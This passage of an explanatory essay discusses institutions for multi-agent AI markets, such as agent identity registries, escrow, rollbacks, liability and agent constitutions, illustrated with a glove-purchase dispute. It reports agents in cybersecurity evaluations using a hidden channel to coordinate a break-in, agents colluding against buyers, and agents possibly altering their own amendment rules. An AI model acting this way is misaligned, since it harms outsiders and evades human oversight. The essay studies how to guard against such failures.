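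The experiment would need about 70 groups for each of the eight combinations, or 560 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 52.5% to 75%, and more after correcting for multiple tests. Rehm had 40 groups per arrangement, with only five for each model.

An experimenter could also separate the quality of the laws from the effect of having written them by copying a successful group's laws and imposing them on a new group running on the same model. Dal Bó and colleagues' students cooperated more when their group had chosen the fine. If the second group of agents did as well as the first, having written the laws would matter less for these agents than choosing the fine did for the students, and a designer could reuse the laws.

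## What should be in place before many agents are deployed together?

In most of these experiments, one research team ran all the agents, recorded what they did and could stop them at any time. Nobody has that power when agents from different businesses meet on the open internet, where the losses are also real. Each agent has its own owner, model and instructions, and no owner can change another owner's agent.

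Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent orders 200 boxes of gloves from a seller's agent for $3,000, pays at once and expects them by Friday. No gloves arrive, and the clinic has to buy replacements elsewhere for $3,800. The seller's agent says the carrier delivered the order. To settle the dispute, the two businesses need five things that they can't easily create once it has started.

| What has to exist | The question it answers | Main support |
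|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent made the deal, and for whom? | Human analogy, mainly company registration |
| Records | What did the agents agree, and what happened to the gloves? | Experiments, though with simple programs |
| A forum | Who decides whether the seller broke the agreement? | Human analogy and theory |
| A remedy | How does the clinic get its money back? | Experiments with language models |
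| A liable person | Who pays if the agent has no money? | Human analogy |

### Who is behind the agent?

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare training an agent to behave well with training a driver. They propose shared systems outside the agent that affect how it deals with others, as traffic lights and speed cameras do for drivers. One of these, identity binding, verifies who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different owners and behave differently. Certificates can add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use.

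Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific design from a workshop of 25 people in August 2026. The seller registers its agent with a third party, which issues the agent a pseudonymous identifier. The clinic sees only the identifier, but the third party can trace it to the seller if there is a dispute. For a $3,000 order, the clinic might only confirm that the identifier exists. For a $300,000 order, it might also ask for the agent's profile, which lists the underlying model, the owner and what the owner has authorised the agent to do.

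The design must handle agents that split, merge or copy themselves. If the seller's agent hands the order to a helper that exists for 20 milliseconds, the trail still has to lead to the seller. Privacy also conflicts with reputation. The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means each business sees a different one. Two cheated buyers then couldn't tell they had dealt with the same agent unless the registry connected their complaints.

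The workshop's design could start with voluntary adoption by industry, but Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants the law to require public registration. A company already has to register an address where it will accept legal papers, so a customer with a claim doesn't have to track down its shareholders. A private registry can manage relations between its members, but it can't handle a claim by an outsider, such as a patient harmed by defective gloves.

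Under Hadfield's proposal, the clinic would also have to check the agent's registration, just as employers have to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Revoking the registration would act as an off-switch, because buyers would have to stop dealing with the agent. This resembles the boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, but adds a penalty for buyers who don't join. The penalty reduces second-order free riding, as long as the state is willing to pay for enforcement. But the analogy with companies is imperfect, since an owner can copy an agent and offer it under a new name much faster than anyone can rebuild a company.

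Registration also creates risks for honest owners. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked identity data could expose whistleblowers or help attackers choose valuable targets. This is a good argument for requiring more identification as the stakes rise, rather than full identification for every purchase.

### Evidence and refunds

For the gloves, the useful records are the agreed terms, the seller's instructions to its agent and the carrier's delivery scan, stored where neither side can alter them. In Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden's mining settlement, changing one rule about evidence prevented most wrongful verdicts. Its inhabitants were simple programs, but any judge given only two contradictory stories will have trouble deciding between them.

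In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how long such records should last. A permanent blacklist could exclude an agent over one accident, and buyers may concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable histories. But they also cite a model by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records. As a compromise, a marketplace could keep the evidence of each deal intact but let old breaches count less in an agent's rating, though so far only arguments support this.

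The simplest remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the clinic's $3,000 and pays the seller after delivery. Software can run the escrow, but it needs a way to confirm that the gloves arrived. If it relies on the clinic's word, the clinic could keep the gloves and deny receiving them. Escrow therefore protects the money during a dispute but doesn't settle the dispute. Experiments give some support to such remedies. Deposits reduced deception among GPT-4o sellers, and immediate restitution worked better than ejecting an offender from a shared resource.

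If the clinic has already paid the seller, a bank or platform could reverse the payment, which Chan and colleagues call a rollback. This would return the $3,000 but not the extra $800 the replacements cost. Easy rollbacks also give owners less reason to supervise their agents and leave sellers unsure of their income. Chan and colleagues suggest using insurance terms to limit this. With a $300 deductible, for example, the clinic would recover $2,700 and have a reason to check the seller next time.

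Hadfield and colleagues also propose restricting which payments agents can make and freezing the accounts of rogue agents. But if the restrictions are too tight, agents may turn to cryptocurrencies, and then nobody could reverse the clinic's payment.

A business that can't afford all of this should probably begin with rollbacks and a way for people to review its agents' actions. Chan and colleagues point out that these work even if few others adopt them, while an agent ID is useless unless other parties recognise it.

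### Who decides, and who pays?

A court could decide whether the gloves arrived, but a hearing might easily cost more than the gloves. The contract could instead name a cheaper forum, perhaps a program that examines the records, with an appeal to a person. The long-lived communities Ostrom studied also had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, but they were communities of people, and a language-model judge may not do as well.

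Adding more judges may not help much. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that supervising models can share the biases of the agents they supervise. Suppose three judges each miss one false claim in ten. All three will miss the same claim only once in a thousand if their errors are independent, but may do so as often as once in ten if they are copies of one model. A forum should therefore use different models and give some of the authority to people. This recommendation rests on a conceptual argument, not an experiment on courts.

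If the clinic wins, someone has to pay. One approach Hadfield and Koh describe is to make a registered person or company legally responsible for everything an agent does. But courts seldom hold people liable for things they could not foresee, and an owner is normally liable only for what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do. Suppose the seller told its agent to sell surplus stock, and the agent sold stock it had made up. The seller could argue that it never authorised the sale, and the clinic could reply that the agent appeared to have authority.

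The alternative is legal personhood, which would let the clinic sue the agent itself. That helps only if the agent has assets a court can seize. If it has $200 in its account, the clinic can't recover $3,800, and the owner may have used the agent to escape the debt. Hadfield thinks agents may well need personhood eventually, for the same reasons that companies did, though Hadfield and colleagues note that existing liability and company law might be enough. Until legislators settle this, a marketplace can require every agent to have a named owner and either insurance or a deposit. This recommendation is based on how people handle similar risks with companies and drivers.

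### Which measures are in force?

Very little of this is law. According to Hadfield, the United States registers companies and certain products that may contain AI, but has no registration system specifically for AI. China registers algorithms and chatbots, but that system is not meant for finding out whom an agent represents in a contract. As of late August 2026, Argentina's congress was still considering a bill to create companies that humans own but agents run. Delaware had introduced a similar proposal in July.

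The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but it isn't a working identity system. NIST's staff were still publishing introductory posts on agent identity in the second half of 2026. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argues for a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, discusses how to design one. These posts are not binding, and NIST's standards are usually voluntary. In August, the government also had no unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

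The engineers who write the internet's technical standards haven't settled the matter either. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that it came up repeatedly at their meeting in San Francisco. They have worked for decades on many of the underlying problems, such as how to delegate authority and hold someone accountable for its use.

Private systems have moved faster. Agents can already use shared protocols to find, message and pay each other, and the ERC-8004 registry lists many of them. But a blockchain account may not be traceable to anyone the clinic could sue, and the registry's ratings are easy to fake.

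### How much should designers build in advance?

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone argue in *A Society of Researchers* (2026) that a large population of agents will organise itself if its designers don't organise it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a hidden channel and turned it into a message board, which they used to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, they had a division of labour, recruiters, mailboxes and a way to sign messages.

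One incident can't show that every large population will do this, and the agents on Moltbook didn't even agree on which of them were influential. But if a designer supplies no institution, the agents may still form one, and it may serve purposes that nobody intended.

Asaria and colleagues designed a society of about 10,000 research agents. Labs compete for computing time, and a panel of AI judges scores their proposals. One person controls the budget but assigns no work. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared this society with unorganised agents given the same computing power, so they can't say how much the institutions add.

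*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a constitution for agents with many different owners. Agents write the working rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Other software carries out the rules, and humans judge disputes and bear the penalties for what their agents did. In a glove market, the agents could vote to require escrow, the software would hold the money, and the seller would bear any penalty for cheating.

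Making owners accountable protects outsiders only if the rules also penalize owners for harming outsiders. In the Cournot market, the firms served their owners well by dividing the market at the buyers' expense. This is a problem for Ruan and Zhang's expectation that a group of agents will behave acceptably if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable. Ruan and Zhang plan to test their design with up to 1,000 agents and have published their hypotheses in advance, but they have no results yet.

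*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes an even larger blueprint. It derives 16 institutions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs, and divides them into 64 functions. Ruan looked for these functions in the ecosystem around OpenClaw, a popular system for running agents, and found at most 12 (19%). Ruan also argues that five existing frameworks, including the NIST initiative and the EU AI Act, would leave important gaps even if a society adopted all of them. Ruan recommends building the missing institutions now, before agents' habits become hard to change.

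The low score shows that the ecosystem lacks institutions on Parsons's list, but not that it needs them. One of the 16 is "kinship and socialization", and it is hard to see how its absence would matter to the clinic. The list may help designers spot something they have forgotten, but the argument for building every institution on it depends on accepting a theory of human societies. The case for acting early has somewhat better support in human history, since North found that existing rules constrain later ones. The same finding is also a reason to avoid fixing too many rules before anyone knows what works.

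A competing approach relies less on fixed rules or values, because no text can cover every situation and communities keep changing their minds. Suppose the clinic's agent learns that a glove supplier has lost a small court case and not paid. Whether the agent should still buy from that supplier may depend on whether an appeal is pending and on what local businesses consider acceptable. Hadfield and Koh note that people use shared norms to fill such gaps in their agreements, and ask how developers could make agents normatively competent in the same way.

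Such an agent would predict how the relevant community would judge an act and how likely punishment is, then adjust its behavior. The same skill would help it find violations that nobody punishes, so it must also be willing to comply when it could get away with breaking the norm. It also needs somewhere to look up authoritative judgments, so this approach still requires institutions. For example, a trade association might run a service that answers agents' questions about unpaid court judgments, and refer hard cases to a human jury.

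Experiments support the lookup service more than they support relying on agents to learn norms for themselves. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when Li and colleagues told it the norm. For now, marketplace operators should publish their norms in a form agents can query, even if they hope agents will later learn norms unaided.

These disagreements are partly testable. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) recommends evaluating a model within its institution, because individually aligned agents can still cause harm together. Its proposed tests would vary the mix of agents, the shared resource, the enforcement method and the ways to repair damage. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions.

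Before opening the glove market, its operator could test the intended mix of models on honest sales, lost deliveries and false claims, with and without escrow, and count how often the right party ends up with the money. Experiments in Emergence World support testing the models together, because agents there behaved differently when placed with agents running on other models. Testing has to continue after launch. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies regularly publish reports, possibly every quarter, on how their models behave in use, including any attempts to collude. They argue by extension from the reports that companies already publish before release.

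### When the institution causes the harm

Copying software costs almost nothing, so a successful institution could spread quickly, along with its flaws. Suppose 1,000 marketplaces need a dispute procedure, and any new design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If each marketplace designs its own, about 50 will have flawed procedures, and they can copy one of the other 950. If all of them adopt one template, there is a 95% chance that none is flawed and a 5% chance that all are. The average number of flawed procedures is the same, but if the shared template is flawed, no marketplace has a working alternative to copy.

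As an example of correlated mistakes, Hadfield and Koh cite a 2010 crash that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and that automated trading probably worsened. To limit this risk, operators could introduce a template in a few marketplaces first and keep more than one design in use. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents separate channels, so that a service could shut those channels in an emergency and stay open to people. The case for these safeguards is mostly argument and analogy. Fei and colleagues' experiments give some support for testing a template locally, because the best way to organise the teams they tested differed from model to model.

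A platform owner could also run the institution in its own interest. If one company runs the registry, the payments and the court, and earns a commission on each sale, it loses money whenever the clinic wins a refund. Chan and colleagues cite the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

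A marketplace should have an independent court and let agents take their records with them when they leave. Human experience supports the independent court. The right to leave has only indirect experimental support. In a study by Gürerk and colleagues, participants who could switch communities every round accepted sanctions.

Hadfield proposes another safeguard, regulatory markets, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private regulators to achieve them. A government could require a low rate of wrongful rulings, for example, and withdraw the licence of a regulator that tolerates more. Without that threat, companies might choose the most lenient regulator. The proposal is still theoretical, and it works only if the government can measure the outcome.

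Rules that people can't read are a different danger. Ruan and Zhang see smart contracts as transparent because anyone can inspect the code, whereas an agent's reasoning is hidden. But public code can still mislead people, as the supposed lottery in Rehm's fishery experiment did, and it can fail in an emergency that nobody tested, as the law to help poor members did. So each rule should have a plain-language version, and people who didn't write it should run the code on cases of their own choosing, including emergencies.

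Agents that can change their rules might also change who may change those rules. AgentCity limits this with three levels of contract. Agents write the rules for particular tasks, but they can't amend the procedures for making those rules, and only humans can change the foundational contracts. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the design has no defence if the human judges fail and most of the agents are hostile. The main support for this division is its resemblance to human constitutions, because no experiment has compared different limits on amendment.

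Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the people who give it are overwhelmed or misinformed. If agents propose 200 amendments a day and each takes ten minutes to read, reading one day's proposals takes more than 33 hours. Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore alerts that come too often and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Reviewers also need a source of facts that the agents can't alter. In one of Rehm's experiments on agents, false information swayed the voters, which gives some support to this precaution.

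It would make sense to require human approval only for changes to voting, identity, enforcement and the amendment procedure. A reviewer could then spend their time on proposals such as letting agents dismiss the judge, and skip routine changes such as a new deadline for delivering gloves.
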